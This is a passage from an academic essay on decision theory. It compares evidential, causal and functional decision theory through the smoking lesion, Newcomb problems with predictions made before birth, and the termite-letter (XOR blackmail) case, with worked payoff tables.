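Arif Ahmed's version, in a 2014 book, has two premises. The first is that the bad thing behind the correlation leads people to choose the pleasant option only by influencing the desires and beliefs they have before they decide. The second is that the agent knows those desires and beliefs well enough that her choice gives her no further evidence of the bad thing.

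The second premise is hard to satisfy when the stakes are this unequal. Suppose Susan is 99 percent sure that she has the craving. Most people with the craving smoke, so abstaining would be evidence that she lacks it, and would lower her probability of having the lesion from about 87.4 to 81.3 percent. That reduction is worth more than 60,000 to her, so EDT recommends abstaining. With these numbers, she has to be about 99.985 percent sure of the craving before EDT permits smoking.

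Huttegger tries to avoid assuming that the agent knows her own beliefs and desires from the start. According to Khan, Huttegger's agent learns them by deliberating, in a process adapted from Skyrms. As the agent leans toward one option, she recalculates in light of that leaning, and the correlation between her act and the state of the world fades. Khan shows that in problems with the same structure as Newcomb's, this leads to the causal answer however one fills in the details, but that in Death in Damascus the details matter. Khan's example of the metatickle argument is a smoking case with Newcomb's structure, so Huttegger's agent should end up smoking.

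Huw Price defends EDT differently. He argues that a deliberating agent cannot treat her own act as evidence of its causes, because from her point of view the act is still up to her. If he is right, the defense does not require Susan to know whether she has a craving. On his view, an observer can use the statistics about smoking as evidence about Susan, but she cannot do so while deciding whether to smoke.

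*Egan and Agents* discusses Price's defense as an alternative to its own repair of EDT. The repair begins with a test for whether EDT would mislead the agent. If it would, she should calculate with made-up conditional probabilities that are equal for all her options. For Susan, this means supposing the lesion is equally likely whether or not she smokes, which makes the expected value of smoking higher by 1,000. But the test holds fixed the hypothesis that the state is causally independent of her act, so the repair doesn't suit an evidentialist who wants to do without the notion of cause.

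Khan notes that the reasoning behind the tickle defense also leads Eells's agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since her act is no evidence about the million once she knows her own mind. If the defense succeeds, EDT gives the same answer as causal decision theory in both cases, and its followers no longer get rich. Ahmed uses the defense in medical cases but still favors taking one box. He can do both only if the prediction remains correlated with the choice after the agent knows her own desires and beliefs. A predictor who follows her reasoning to its end could create such a correlation, unlike a lesion that merely makes cigarettes attractive.

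### A lesion that changes people's decision theory

The tickle defense assumes that the common cause works through beliefs and desires. Suppose instead that the lesion has no effect on cravings but makes people more likely to adopt CDT. Of the people with the lesion, 80 percent follow CDT and 20 percent follow EDT, and these shares are reversed among people without it. Everyone gets the same pleasure from smoking and knows it.

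Susan can now learn nothing about the lesion from her desires, because everyone has them. Followers of CDT smoke. If followers of EDT abstain, smokers have the lesion 80 percent of the time and abstainers 20 percent of the time, as before. If Susan does not know which theory she follows, smoking is evidence that she follows CDT and therefore that she probably has the lesion. EDT recommends that she abstain, no matter how well she knows her desires.

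Eells set such cases aside on the grounds that an agent will expect whatever made her rational, such as her training and genetic makeup, to overwhelm any influence of the common cause on how she decides. This is plausible for most diseases, but it is a claim about what agents usually believe, and one can describe an agent who believes otherwise.

A better reply for the evidentialist is to assume that Susan knows which decision theory she follows. If she is certain that she follows EDT, her probability of having the lesion is 20 percent whether or not she smokes. She will then smoke, because her expected value is −199,000 if she does and −200,000 if she doesn't. Other followers of EDT who are certain that they follow it will smoke too. Everybody then smokes, so smoking is no longer correlated with the lesion, although following CDT still is.

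So EDT can recommend smoking or not smoking, depending on how well its followers know themselves and what they expect of each other. Yudkowsky and Soares object more generally that EDT's recommendations depend on the probabilities its follower gives to her own acts. CDT and FDT recommend smoking regardless.

With this lesion, a simple comparison of wealth or health can also be badly misleading. Even if everyone smokes, followers of EDT average −199,000 and followers of CDT −799,000, a difference of 600,000 between groups that act the same way. If a tester assigned the theories at random and everyone smoked, both groups would average −499,000.

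### Good news about a daughter

People can follow a theory without being better off because of it, and this matters for an argument by Yudkowsky and Soares. They write that defenders of all three theories could agree that it would be great news that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because people who follow FDT get more of what they want. They say it would then be strange if another theory were correct.

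MacAskill was answering this argument in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* when he said that he would hope his daughter followed EDT if she might have a gene that causes cancer. He added that if he knew she didn't have the gene, he would hope she followed CDT, presumably because only the pleasure of smoking would then be at stake.

Whether the first hope makes sense depends on how the gene works. If it works by producing a craving and doesn't influence which theory people adopt, then her father learns nothing about her genes from hearing that she follows EDT. Her abstaining shouldn't reassure him either, since a follower of EDT who relies on the general statistics abstains with or without the gene. He should hope that she has no craving, and he has a slight reason to hope that she follows CDT and gets to enjoy smoking.

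The hope makes more sense if the gene affects which decision theory people follow, as in the last example. Before he hears anything, her father thinks there is a 50 percent chance that she has the gene. If he hears that she has come to follow EDT on her own, the chance falls to 20 percent, and he is right to be relieved.

But suppose she has not yet adopted a theory and will accept whichever one is taught in the textbook her father buys her. If he buys one that teaches EDT, she will follow EDT because of the book, which is no evidence about her genes, so her risk remains 50 percent. If the EDT book leads her to abstain, her expected payoff is −500,000, compared with −499,000 if he buys a book that teaches CDT. EDT also recommends that he buy the CDT book, as long as his choice is no evidence about her genes.

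The daughter has no better reason than her father to choose EDT for the sake of her health. She either has the gene or doesn't, and studying a different theory will not change that. CDT and FDT both imply this. EDT may imply otherwise if she doesn't know which theory she is inclined to adopt, because finding herself adopting EDT would be evidence that she lacks the gene. But this is the same reasoning that favored abstaining in Susan's case, applied to choosing a theory instead of whether to smoke.

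MacAskill's example therefore gives no one a reason to adopt EDT, but it does show that welcome news is a poor test of a theory. Yudkowsky and Soares make a better argument in their next remark, where they imagine parents hiding decision theory textbooks for fear that their children will adopt the "correct" theory and do worse. These parents are worried about what the book would cause. If a predictor will study their daughter next week, a book that persuades her to take one box makes her more likely to find the million.

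## A prediction made before the agent was born

No textbook can help the daughter find the million if the predictor made his prediction before she was born. Suppose he studied her parents' genes and the town where they planned to raise her, then set up Newcomb's two boxes for her to open at forty. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds $1,000,000 or nothing. He predicts correctly for 99 percent of the people who take one box and 99 percent of those who take both.

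The payoffs and the correlation are the same as in an ordinary Newcomb problem, so one-boxers still end up richer. But the daughter's disposition did not cause the prediction, because she did not exist yet. Instead, facts from before her birth led to both:

```
facts before birth ---> decision rule ---> act ---> winnings
        |                                              ^
        +-------------> prediction --------------------+
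```

The causes now form the same pattern as in the smoking lesion.

### Testing whatever produced the agent

Greene holds that a case like this no longer tests the agent's decision theory, because no theory she adopts can influence a prediction made before she was born.

A tester could still vary something earlier, such as the parents' genes, and would find that some ways of producing people lead to richer people than others. Greene says this tests an "agent generator" instead of an agent. He thinks the question can be fascinating, but that its answer is not evidence of how rationally the resulting people decide. For example, a couple who know that the predictor will examine their embryo next week have a causal reason to choose an embryo likely to grow into a one-boxer. Their daughter does not have that reason forty years later, because she is not choosing an embryo.

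Greene recommends smoking in the lesion case because no decision theory affects who has the lesion. The daughter's decision theory did not affect the prediction either, so by the same reasoning she should take both boxes, though Greene does not say how many she should take.

### A coin toss that the predictor foresaw

In a hypothetical trial, the predictor fills boxes for 2,000 people before they are born. Half grow up to be one-boxers and half two-boxers. The million is there for 990 of the one-boxers and 10 of the two-boxers, so one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000.

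Now suppose that a tester steps in before anyone chooses. She tosses a fair coin for each person, then trains those who get heads to take one box and those who get tails to take both. If the predictor did not foresee any of this, his boxes are still full for half the people, and about half of each new group will find the million. If he did foresee it, he filled the boxes to match what the training would produce. The averages are:

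| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody interferes | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Tester assigns dispositions, unforeseen | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Tester assigns dispositions, foreseen | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The coin tosses are still fair when the predictor foresees them. But experimenters also use random assignment to make sure that the groups do not already differ in anything else that affects the result. Here the groups do differ, because nearly everyone who gets heads had a million waiting before the tester picked up the coin.

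A drug trial could go wrong in the same way. Suppose somebody foresees which patients will receive a new drug and secretly cures them the week before. Those patients end up healthier, but the drug did not help them. In Greene's trial with the psychologist, by contrast, the assignment comes before the deposits and causes the difference in wealth.

A defender of EDT can answer that CDT requires causal independence but EDT does not. EDT considers what a person should expect given her choice, and people who take one box should expect a million. A defender of FDT might also accept the trial with a foreseen assignment, provided that the predictor worked out each person's choice by modeling her trained way of deciding. On the logical reading of FDT, the box's contents then depend on that way of deciding, even though the predictor filled the box first. MacDermott and colleagues avoid these disputes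 by requiring that no predictor could have foreseen the assignment. This requirement lets the trial isolate causal effects, but it also removes the correlation that EDT and FDT take into account.

### When the date decides

Greene's position makes the right choice depend on when the predictor made his prediction. Suppose the predictor made all his predictions at noon on July 1, 2017, a date from one of Greene's examples. Anna was a university student then, and Beth was two years old. The predictor is equally accurate about both. By Greene's method, Anna should take one box because she could already have adopted a decision theory that influenced the prediction, while Beth should take both boxes because she could not have. Yet in both age groups, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers average $11,000.

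Beth's case also shows that the real boundary is the start of Greene's trial, not birth. The trial starts when an agent can first adopt a theory, which doesn't happen at a fixed age.

Greene could reply that the timing of something often affects what it can cause. A vaccine may protect someone who gets it before exposure to a disease but do nothing for someone who gets it afterward. If rationality depends on what adopting a theory causes, it is not arbitrary that the date matters.

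But the agent may not know the date. Let $r$ be the probability that the prediction came late enough for her theory to influence it. A theory that recommends one-boxing gains her $979,000 on average if it did, and costs her $1,000 if it did not. So one-boxing comes out ahead if

$$979{,}000\,r > 1{,}000\,(1-r)$$

which holds when $r$ is above about 0.1 percent. Someone who is unsure of the date should therefore take one box unless she is nearly certain that the prediction came too early. If she then finds a receipt showing that it did, she should take both.

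The date causes a different problem for Meacham's theory. If the theory is read causally, its advice depends on how likely the agent would think it is, without any evidence, that the prediction is still to come. In Greene's example, she would have to judge how likely it is to be before noon on July 1, 2017, ignoring what she knows about the date. That probability would presumably be the sum of the probabilities of her being at each earlier time.

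Suppose she considers 100,000 days equally likely. If the predictor acts at the end of the 200th day, her probability of being early enough is 0.2 percent. That is above the 0.1 percent that one-boxing requires with a nearly perfect predictor, so she should take one box. If he acts at the end of the 50th day, the probability is only 0.05 percent, and she should take both. If the opaque box held $100,000 instead of $1,000,000, one-boxing would require a probability of 1 percent, so she should take both boxes in either case.

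### Binding and rewriting oneself

CDT recommends taking both boxes whether the prediction came yesterday or a century ago. The date matters to a follower of CDT only when she has a chance to change how she will choose later.

Meacham uses a prediction made before the agent's birth to show how little the chance to bind oneself may be worth. He points out that excusing every bad result that happens only to agents who cannot bind themselves would not protect CDT from the argument from wealth. A follower of CDT who can bind herself from birth still cannot influence a prediction made before she was born, so she takes both boxes and usually gets only $1,000.

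The same is true of an agent who can rewrite her own decision procedure. Suppose that a follower of CDT does so at noon on July 1, 2017. She judges the rewrite by what it would cause. If she makes herself a one-boxer for predictions based on studying her after noon, she can expect to gain $1 million each time at a cost of $1,000. For predictions based on studying her earlier, one-boxing would still cost $1,000 and would not put anything in the box. By her standard, the best procedure is therefore to take one box if the predictor studied her after noon and both if he studied her earlier.

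She keeps this exception for life. Thirty years later, she will still take both boxes if the prediction was made at 11:59, a minute before she rewrote herself. A predictor who foresaw how she would rewrite herself will have left the opaque box empty. Before the rewriting, she does not consider this a mistake, since nothing she could write at noon would change what he did a minute earlier. But it means that letting CDT's followers choose a new procedure is not enough to make them followers of FDT.

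### Theories that ignore the date

EDT favors one-boxing no matter when the predictor made his prediction, because the date doesn't enter into its calculation. But the agent's prior knowledge of the box does matter. In a footnote, Meacham considers an agent whose initial beliefs include what the boxes contain. If an agent who follows EDT has known from the start that the opaque box is empty, she takes both boxes and gets only $1,000.

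Meacham denies that this revives the argument from wealth against EDT. That argument applies only to an agent who expects in advance that one-boxing would make her richer but two-boxes when the time comes. An agent who has always known that the box is empty never expected to get anything by one-boxing.

A parent's hopes for a child's decision theory also depend on what the parent knows. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* considers predictors who died long ago. MacAskill writes that he would hope his daughter followed EDT or FDT if he did not know what was in the opaque boxes, and CDT if he knew and she did not. When he does not know the contents, he is hoping for good news about them, which is of no use to him once he has looked inside.

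The date also makes no difference under FDT, but only if the predictor modeled the agent's decision procedure. If he ran an accurate simulation of how she would reason at forty, her procedure and the simulation yield the same output, even though the simulation ran decades earlier. If he only checked whether her parents carried a gene common among one-boxers, his prediction does not depend on her procedure in this way, and FDT recommends taking both boxes.

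### Whether the past settles the choice

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment argues that an agent should ask whether facts that her decision does not affect already determine what she will do. If there is no backward causation, these facts include the laws of nature and everything that happened before the decision. His answer does not depend on when the prediction was made or what method the predictor used.

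He starts from a bet devised by Arif Ahmed. An agent can raise her arm or keep it down, and she is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine which she will do. Her winnings depend on what they determine:

| | They determine that she keeps it down | They do not |
|---|---|---|
| Raises her arm | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Keeps it down | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

Raising her arm pays $9 more in each column, and she cannot change the past or the laws, so standard versions of CDT recommend raising it. But if she raises it, the past and the laws cannot have determined that she would keep it down, so she is certain to lose $1, whereas she is certain to win $1 if she keeps it down. Kment agrees with Ahmed that she should keep it down.

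He thinks CDT goes wrong here by giving weight to impossible combinations, such as raising her arm after a past that rules this out. He compares this to wishful thinking. His remedy is to evaluate each option on the assumption that the unaffected facts leave it open. If the agent is certain that these facts settle her choice, then assuming that they leave one-boxing open amounts to assuming that she will one-box, and the calculation is the same as EDT's. If she is certain that they do not settle it, the calculation is the same as CDT's. If she is unsure, she takes a weighted average:

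$$U(A) = p\cdot EV(A) + (1-p)\cdot CV(A)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the unaffected facts settle whether she does $A$, given that they leave $A$ open. $EV(A)$ is the value EDT gives to $A$ if those facts settle whether she does $A$, and $CV(A)$ is the value CDT gives to $A$ if they do not.

In a Newcomb problem with a 99 percent accurate predictor and an even chance that the box is full, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000 if the agent is certain that the facts settle her choice. If she is certain that they do not, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. These figures match those in the coin-toss illustration. If she is unsure, and thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both whether or not the facts settle her choice, she should take one box as long as she thinks there is more than about a 0.2 percent chance that they do.

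The agent's birth has no special importance in this account. A chance event in her twenties could determine her choice just as her parents' genes could, because both come before it.

The view's advice does change abruptly in another case. If the agent is certain that the unaffected facts make one of her options 99.99 percent likely but do not settle which she takes, she should take both boxes. If she becomes certain that they do settle it, one-boxing becomes better by $979,000. Kment replies that the jump is not surprising, given how he evaluates options. As long as the facts leave some chance of either choice, she learns nothing new about the box by assuming that one-boxing is open. Once they settle the choice, she can infer from the same assumption that she will one-box, and so that the million is almost certainly there.

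This explains where the jump comes from, but someone who finds the jump implausible can take it as a reason to reject Kment's way of evaluating options. Average winnings do not help decide this, because one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000 on both sides of the boundary.

### A predictor who knows only the agent's nationality

FDT needs a boundary of its own, between predictors who model the agent's procedure and those who rely on something else. A predictor who works before her birth may have little to model. MacAskill imagines one who knows only whether the agent is Scottish or English, in a world where Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Suppose, to give this some numbers, that there are as many Scots as English people, that 90 percent of Scots and 10 percent of English people take one box, and that the predictor fills the opaque box for every Scot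 and for nobody else:

| | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Scots | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| English | $0 | $1,000 |
| Average over everyone | $900,000 | $101,000 |

The predictor is right 90 percent of the time without knowing how an individual Scot reasons. MacAskill argues that FDT would treat this as a mere statistical correlation and recommend taking both boxes. He thinks most ways of predicting people rely on correlations of this kind. For instance, a predictor could paint the transparent box green, knowing that green is the agent's favorite color and that she will struggle to leave the box behind. If so, FDT would recommend two-boxing in most Newcomb problems, although the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to be a main reason for accepting the theory.

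The best reply, which MacAskill credits to Abram Demski, is that the agent should take both boxes. A Scot who does so still finds the million, because the predictor relies on her nationality and not on her decision. EDT also recommends both boxes if she knows her nationality, as it does for Blue. EDT and FDT differ only for someone who does not know her nationality, such as a foundling. Her choice would be evidence of where she came from, so EDT recommends taking one box, while FDT still recommends both.

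A commenter on MacAskill's essay distinguishes evidential Newcomb problems, in which the choice is evidence about the prediction, from functional ones, in which the prediction depends on the agent's procedure. Defenders of FDT need to favor one-boxing only in functional problems.

MacAskill answers that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. This is a fair objection to anyone who supports FDT by pointing to the wealth of one-boxers, since foundlings who take one box also average $900,000. To recommend two-boxing here, a defender of FDT has to say that these foundlings are rich because they are Scottish, which is the same kind of explanation Wells gives for Blue's wealth. The defender then needs another reason to count one-boxers' wealth in FDT's favor when the predictor has modeled the agent.

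### From the lesion to the predictor, step by step

MacAskill also doubts that there is a sharp line between statistics and prediction. He begins with a physical process, similar to the lesion, that makes people tend to one-box and causes money to be in their opaque boxes. FDT recommends taking both boxes. He then supposes that another person inspects the process and fills the box if she sees that it will make the agent a one-boxer. MacAskill presumes that FDT now recommends one-boxing, and he finds it arbitrary that another person's involvement should matter so much. In intermediate cases, the inspector understands only part of what she is doing or none of it.

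In another version, the process, which nobody inspects, becomes more complicated and more like an agent in small steps until it amounts to a predictor. At some point, a tiny physical change would have to switch FDT's advice from taking two boxes to taking one.

One commenter rejects the first step, arguing that an inspector who reads the process as a doctor reads a genetic test does not make the process depend on the agent's decision. On this view, FDT still recommends taking both boxes, and its advice changes only if something works out what the agent's reasoning would produce. This reply removes the inspector's arbitrary role, but FDT's advice still switches in the version where the process itself gradually becomes a predictor.

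Several commenters reply that good advice often switches suddenly. A traveler who prefers the cheaper of two similar hotels will switch when its price rises just above the other's. CDT's advice can also change when a small shift in probability makes a different causal structure more likely. But the hotels are almost equally good when the traveler switches, so a mistake would cost her little. If dependence on the agent's procedure is all or nothing, one-boxing goes in a single step from being $1,000 worse than two-boxing to being $979,000 better.

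The comparison with hotels works better if dependence comes in degrees, and one commenter's discussion of the Scots suggests how it could. Suppose that 10 percent of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and that it partly explains their choices. If one of them had reasoned her way to a different choice, the others who read it might have done so too. The statistics for Scots would then have been slightly different, though perhaps not enough to change the prediction.

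Let $s$ be the probability of finding the million if the agent's procedure yields one-boxing, minus the probability if it yields two-boxing. One-boxing then gains her an expected $1,000,000 × s and costs her $1,000, so FDT's advice switches when $s$ reaches 0.1 percent. As the process turns into a 99 percent accurate predictor, $s$ can rise gradually from 0 to 98 percent. The two options are worth the same at the point where the advice switches, as in the case of the hotels.

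This answers the complaint about sharp jumps, but only if there is some way to determine $s$. MacAskill doubts that there is even a fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when a familiar one doesn't. The two calculators compute different things if the sign has its usual meaning abroad, but the same thing in different notation if it means there that the number is positive.

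A commenter replies that the two processes need to match only in the respects that matter to the problem. If a simulation of the agent outputs "deux boîtes" whenever she says "two boxes", the difference in language does not matter. This is a good answer for a predictor who simulates her, because we can check which outputs correspond. It does not help with the fairy tale, where we would have to know how many other readers would have chosen differently if she had.

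## The termite letter

The smoking lesion is an awkward case against EDT, because EDT may let an agent smoke if she knows her own desires. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, prefer a case in which such self-knowledge does not help.

A homeowner has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. She doesn't know whether it is true. A greedy man who is good at predicting people, and who has a strong reputation for honesty, finds out. He also predicts what she would do if she got a certain letter from him. In the letter, he tells her that he knows whether she has termites, and that he is writing because exactly one of these statements is true:

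- She does not have termites, and she is going to pay him $1,000 when she gets the letter.
- She has termites, and she is not going to pay.

If neither statement is true, he does not write. She now has the letter in her hand and must decide whether to pay.

Philosophers call this case XOR blackmail. "XOR" stands for "exclusive or", meaning here that either she has termites or she will pay, but not both. "Blackmail" fits less well, since the man does not threaten her. He did not bring the termites, and he will not remove them if she pays. The case comes from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015), which uses much larger sums.

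### Who gets the letter

Suppose that the predictor never makes a mistake. There are four combinations of letter and termites, and the homeowner's disposition rules out two of them:

| | If she would pay | If she would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Letter and termites | Impossible | Possible |
| Letter and no termites | Possible | Impossible |
| No letter and termites | Possible | Impossible |
| No letter and no termites | Impossible | Possible |

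If she would pay, he can honestly write to her only when her house is sound. If she would refuse, he can honestly write only when it has termites. Her disposition therefore decides when the letter comes, but it has no influence on whether she has termites:

```
decision rule ---> prediction ---> letter <--- termites
      |
      +----------> act
```

In Newcomb's problem, the prediction leads to the money. Here it leads only to a letter.

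In 2017, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published an exchange in which Soares discusses the case with an anonymous commenter. Soares describes the homeowner as choosing between two pairs of possibilities. In one pair, she gets the letter if she has termites and hears nothing if she doesn't. In the other, she hears nothing if she has termites and gets the letter if she doesn't. Termites are just as likely in one pair as in the other. Soares says she has to decide whether to spend $1,000 to make sure that the letter comes only when she has no termites.

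### Two rankings from the same houses

Suppose that 10,000 homeowners would pay and another 10,000 would refuse, and that 1 percent of the houses in each group have termites. If the predictor considers writing to all of them, they lose these amounts:

| | Payers | Refusers |
|---|---|---|
| With a letter | 9,900 people lose $1,000 each | 100 people lose $1,000,000 each |
| Without a letter | 100 people lose $1,000,000 each | 9,900 people lose nothing |
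| Average over everyone | $10,990 | $10,000 |

In each group, termites cost 100 people a million dollars each. The payers also send the predictor a total of $9.9 million, so the refusers are better off by an average of $990 per person.

Among people who get the letter, payers lose $1,000 and refusers lose $1,000,000, so payers are better off by $999,000. Among people who do not get it, refusers are better off by $1,000,000.

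(Levinstein and Soares's own formula gives payers an average loss of $11,000 at these odds, because it charges them $1,000 even when they have termites. But a payer with termites never gets a letter asking her for money, and Soares leaves out this charge in the exchange with the commenter. Refusers do better on either count.)

The ranking reverses because the predictor writes only to payers whose houses are sound and refusers whose houses are infested. Anyone who looks only at the recipients is therefore comparing sound houses with infested ones, so paying seems to protect a house. Similarly, the newspaper report covered only players who had shouted or won, so keeping quiet seemed to help people win.

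Separating people with the lesion from people without it removed a misleading correlation, but separating recipients of the termite letter from everyone else creates one. Narrowing the group can make a comparison fairer if its members share a cause of both the choice and the outcome, but it can make the comparison worse if membership depends on both how people would choose and how things turned out for them.

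### Why EDT pays

A follower of EDT takes the letter as given and asks what else she should expect if she pays or refuses:

$$P(\text{termites} \mid \text{pays, letter}) = 0, \qquad P(\text{termites} \mid \text{refuses, letter}) = 1$$

She expects to lose $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses, so EDT recommends paying.

The predictor does not have to be perfect. Suppose he is right 99 percent of the time about both payers and refusers, and sends the letter whenever his prediction makes one of the two statements true. If she pays after getting the letter, her probability of having termites is about 0.01 percent and her expected loss is about $1,102. If she refuses, the probability is 50 percent and the expected loss is $500,000. Soares thinks a predictor who is right only 51 percent of the time could be enough to give paying the lower expected loss, if termites cost far more than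 the payment. With the sums in this example, he would have to be right about 51.3 percent of the time.

### Why CDT and FDT refuse

CDT and FDT both recommend keeping the money, but for different reasons.

A follower of CDT also takes the letter into account, and it may convince her that she has termites. But she then treats that probability as fixed while she compares her options. If it is $p$, her expected losses are:

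$$\text{paying: } 1{,}000{,}000\,p + 1{,}000, \qquad \text{refusing: } 1{,}000{,}000\,p$$

Refusing saves her $1,000 whatever $p$ is. If she is sure that she will refuse and trusts the predictor, she is sure that she has termites. She thinks that if she had paid, she would still have received the letter and had termites, and the predictor would have been wrong.

Under FDT, she considers what would happen if her decision procedure responded differently to the letter, both in her own head and in the predictor's model of her. A different response would not change whether she has termites, but it would change whether he sends the letter. She therefore compares the average losses over everyone, which are $10,990 for paying and $10,000 for refusing. If she has termites, she reasons that the letter would not have come if she were someone who pays.

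Refusing saves $990 by FDT's calculation and $1,000 by CDT's. The figures differ because CDT takes the letter as given, while FDT considers how a disposition to pay affects the chance of getting one. A payer gets no letter, and so pays nothing, in the 1 percent of cases in which she has termites. Suppose instead that the predictor encloses a $5,000 check with every letter, and that the recipient may keep it whether or not she pays. CDT still recommends refusing, since she already has the check. But FDT recommends paying, because payers get a check 99 percent of the time and refusers only 1 percent of the time. Payers therefore lose an average of $6,040, and refusers lose $9,950. The two theories agree about the original letter because receiving it is worth nothing in itself.

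The commenter in the exchange with Soares thinks the best strategy changes when the letter arrives. Beforehand, it is best to be someone who never pays. But a person who knows she will get the letter is better off paying, because if she pays, she must be in a world where she has no termites. Soares answers that paying has no effect on termites, so anyone who pays is "basically just burning $1000". This is CDT's reason for refusing, and it is unlikely to persuade a defender of EDT, who can agree that paying has no effect on termites and still count paying as evidence that there are none.

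Soares also gives an FDT reason for refusing. To decide whether to write, the predictor has to imagine the homeowner holding the letter in a house without termites. If she would refuse there, the letter would be false, so he cannot send it. Soares suggests that she reason as if she did not know whether her situation was real or only imagined by the predictor. If she is really holding the letter and refuses, she does have termites, and refusing does nothing about them. Being someone who refuses benefits her in the other 99 percent of cases, when her house is sound and nobody asks her for money.

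### Which group the test should use

One way to choose a comparison group is to ask what a tester would find if she ran Greene's two trials, which assign either decision theories or acts. In the first, she gives people theories that recommend paying or refusing before the predictor studies them. In the second, she waits until the letters are out and tells recipients at random to pay or refuse, in a way that the predictor did not foresee. There are 10,000 recipients in all, 9,900 from among the payers and 100 from among the refusers, so 1 percent of them have termites. These are the average losses:

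| | Paying | Refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Tester assigns theories before the predictions | $10,990 | $10,000 |
| Tester assigns acts to people with letters | $11,000 | $10,000 |
| Nobody interferes, and only people with letters count | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

The two trials had opposite results in Newcomb's problem, but here both favor refusing. The trial of acts includes only people with letters, so leaving everyone else out is not in itself a mistake. Paying looks better only if the tester leaves them out and also lets the recipients act as the predictor expected.

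Wells's standard of equal opportunity also supports refusing. Overall, the same proportion of payers and refusers start with sound houses. But among those who receive the letter, every payer has a sound house and no refuser does, so the payers' smaller losses are no more evidence of good judgment than Blue's winnings were.

The best argument for counting only recipients is that the homeowner knows she is one of them. People usually do better when they use everything they know, and most refusers never got a letter like hers. Under Ahmed's rule, a comparison should include only people with the same information, which here means the recipients. In Newcomb's problem, it means all the players, because they all see the same thing before they choose. A defender of EDT can therefore cite the wealth of one-boxers and dismiss the refusers' advantage by the same standard.

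But if she is consistent in this way, she cannot use wealth as independent evidence. Schwarz complained that the argument from wealth only repeats EDT's own calculation, and the same is true of this comparison. It also leaves out the 100 payers who had termites and got no letter because they would have paid. A comparison meant to show how well a disposition serves people should not use that disposition to exclude some of those it served badly.

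Isaacs and Levinstein apply the steps of Ahmed and Price's argument from wealth to John, the prisoner with the colored lights, and so turn the argument against EDT. In his case, people who do not pay foreseeably end up with more on average than people who do. The argument also works for the termite letter if the average includes everyone.

Levinstein co-wrote work on both cases, and he and Isaacs think John's case shows more clearly what is wrong with EDT. One of their reasons is that John tampers with the signal himself, whereas the homeowner only answers a letter. EDT is also easier to defend in the termite case, because recipients who pay do lose less than recipients who refuse.

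### Accepting the payment

A defender of EDT can accept that the homeowner should pay, and Levinstein and Soares expect this view to tempt some of their readers. If the predictor is perfect, no recipient who pays has termites, and every recipient who refuses does. A homeowner who pays will not wish she had joined those who refused.

But her payment does not protect any house, and it lets others profit from people like her. A predictor who knows that a town's homeowners follow EDT can write to everyone whose house is sound and collect $1,000 from each. If he found a new rumor of the same kind every month, he would take an average of $11,880 a year from each homeowner. She would still suffer exactly as many disasters as her neighbors who refuse to pay.

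The cost is much larger in the original version by Soares and Fallenstein. An artificial agent that trades stocks sees a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who has read its source code and can predict it perfectly asks for $100 million on the same terms as in the termite letter. An agent disposed to refuse loses an average of $600,000, whereas one disposed to pay loses an average of $100.2 million, because it hands over $100 million in the 99.6 percent of cases without a scandal. Under EDT, the agent still pays once the message arrives, since it then expects to lose $100 million by paying and $150 million by refusing.

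### Committing in advance

Before the letter arrives, EDT instead recommends committing to refuse. At that point, a decision to become someone who refuses is no evidence about termites, so a homeowner who follows EDT prefers the refuser's expected loss of $10,000 to the payer's $10,990. She should be willing to spend up to $990 to bind herself to refusing, provided the predictor has not yet made his prediction and will take her commitment into account. For example, she might hire someone to open her mail and throw away any such letter.

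This would save her money, but only if she thinks of the danger in time and can make the commitment binding. Someone who first learns about the scheme from the letter is too late to commit. Giving this reply also means conceding that EDT, applied before the letter comes, advises against being disposed to follow it afterward. Followers of CDT are in the same position in Newcomb's problem, but they need no commitment against the termite letter because they would refuse to pay anyway.

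An evidentialist could try to get the benefit without an actual commitment by adopting Meacham's theory, on which an agent should do what she would have bound herself to do at the start. Even on an evidential reading of "if", she should then refuse, because a strategy of refusing is no evidence of termites before anyone has seen a letter. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that she should also one-box on this theory, but because one-boxing fits a hypothetical earlier plan, not because it is good news. Adopting the theory therefore means giving up the idea behind EDT, that an agent should judge each act in the light of all her present evidence.

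### Denying that the correlation survives

The remaining reply, of which Eells's tickle defense is an example, is that the homeowner knows something that stops her act from being evidence about termites. Levinstein and Soares hold that the tickle defense fails here, and they are right if the predictor is infallible. Whatever else she knows about herself, the letter guarantees that she will pay if and only if her house has no termites. So as long as she thinks she might pay or might not, paying is conclusive evidence that the house has none.

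She could escape by being completely certain that she will refuse. The value of paying is then undefined in EDT, because a probability conditional on an event of probability zero is undefined. But if she thinks there is even one chance in a billion that she will pay, EDT still values paying at −$1,000 and refusing at −$1,000,000, so it recommends paying. And if she is completely certain that she will pay, the value of refusing is undefined. EDT does not determine which of these certainties she should have, so somebody would first have to work out the right answer by other means.

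Some philosophers have tried to repair EDT by having the agent reconsider her decision. In one version, an option is acceptable, or ratifiable, only if it still seems best on the assumption that she has decided on it. Whether this helps depends on what the predictor foresees. Suppose he foresees her decision but not a slip between deciding and acting. If she has decided to pay, she can infer that her house is sound, and if she has decided to refuse, she can infer that she has termites. In both cases she would do better to keep her money, so only refusing is ratifiable.

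But suppose he also foresees slips. If she has decided to refuse and then pays by accident, the letter means that her house is sound, so paying looks better even given that she has decided to refuse. Only paying is then ratifiable. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that such a requirement would probably change EDT's advice to John, but they doubt that it belongs in a decision theory, partly because it sometimes rules out every option.

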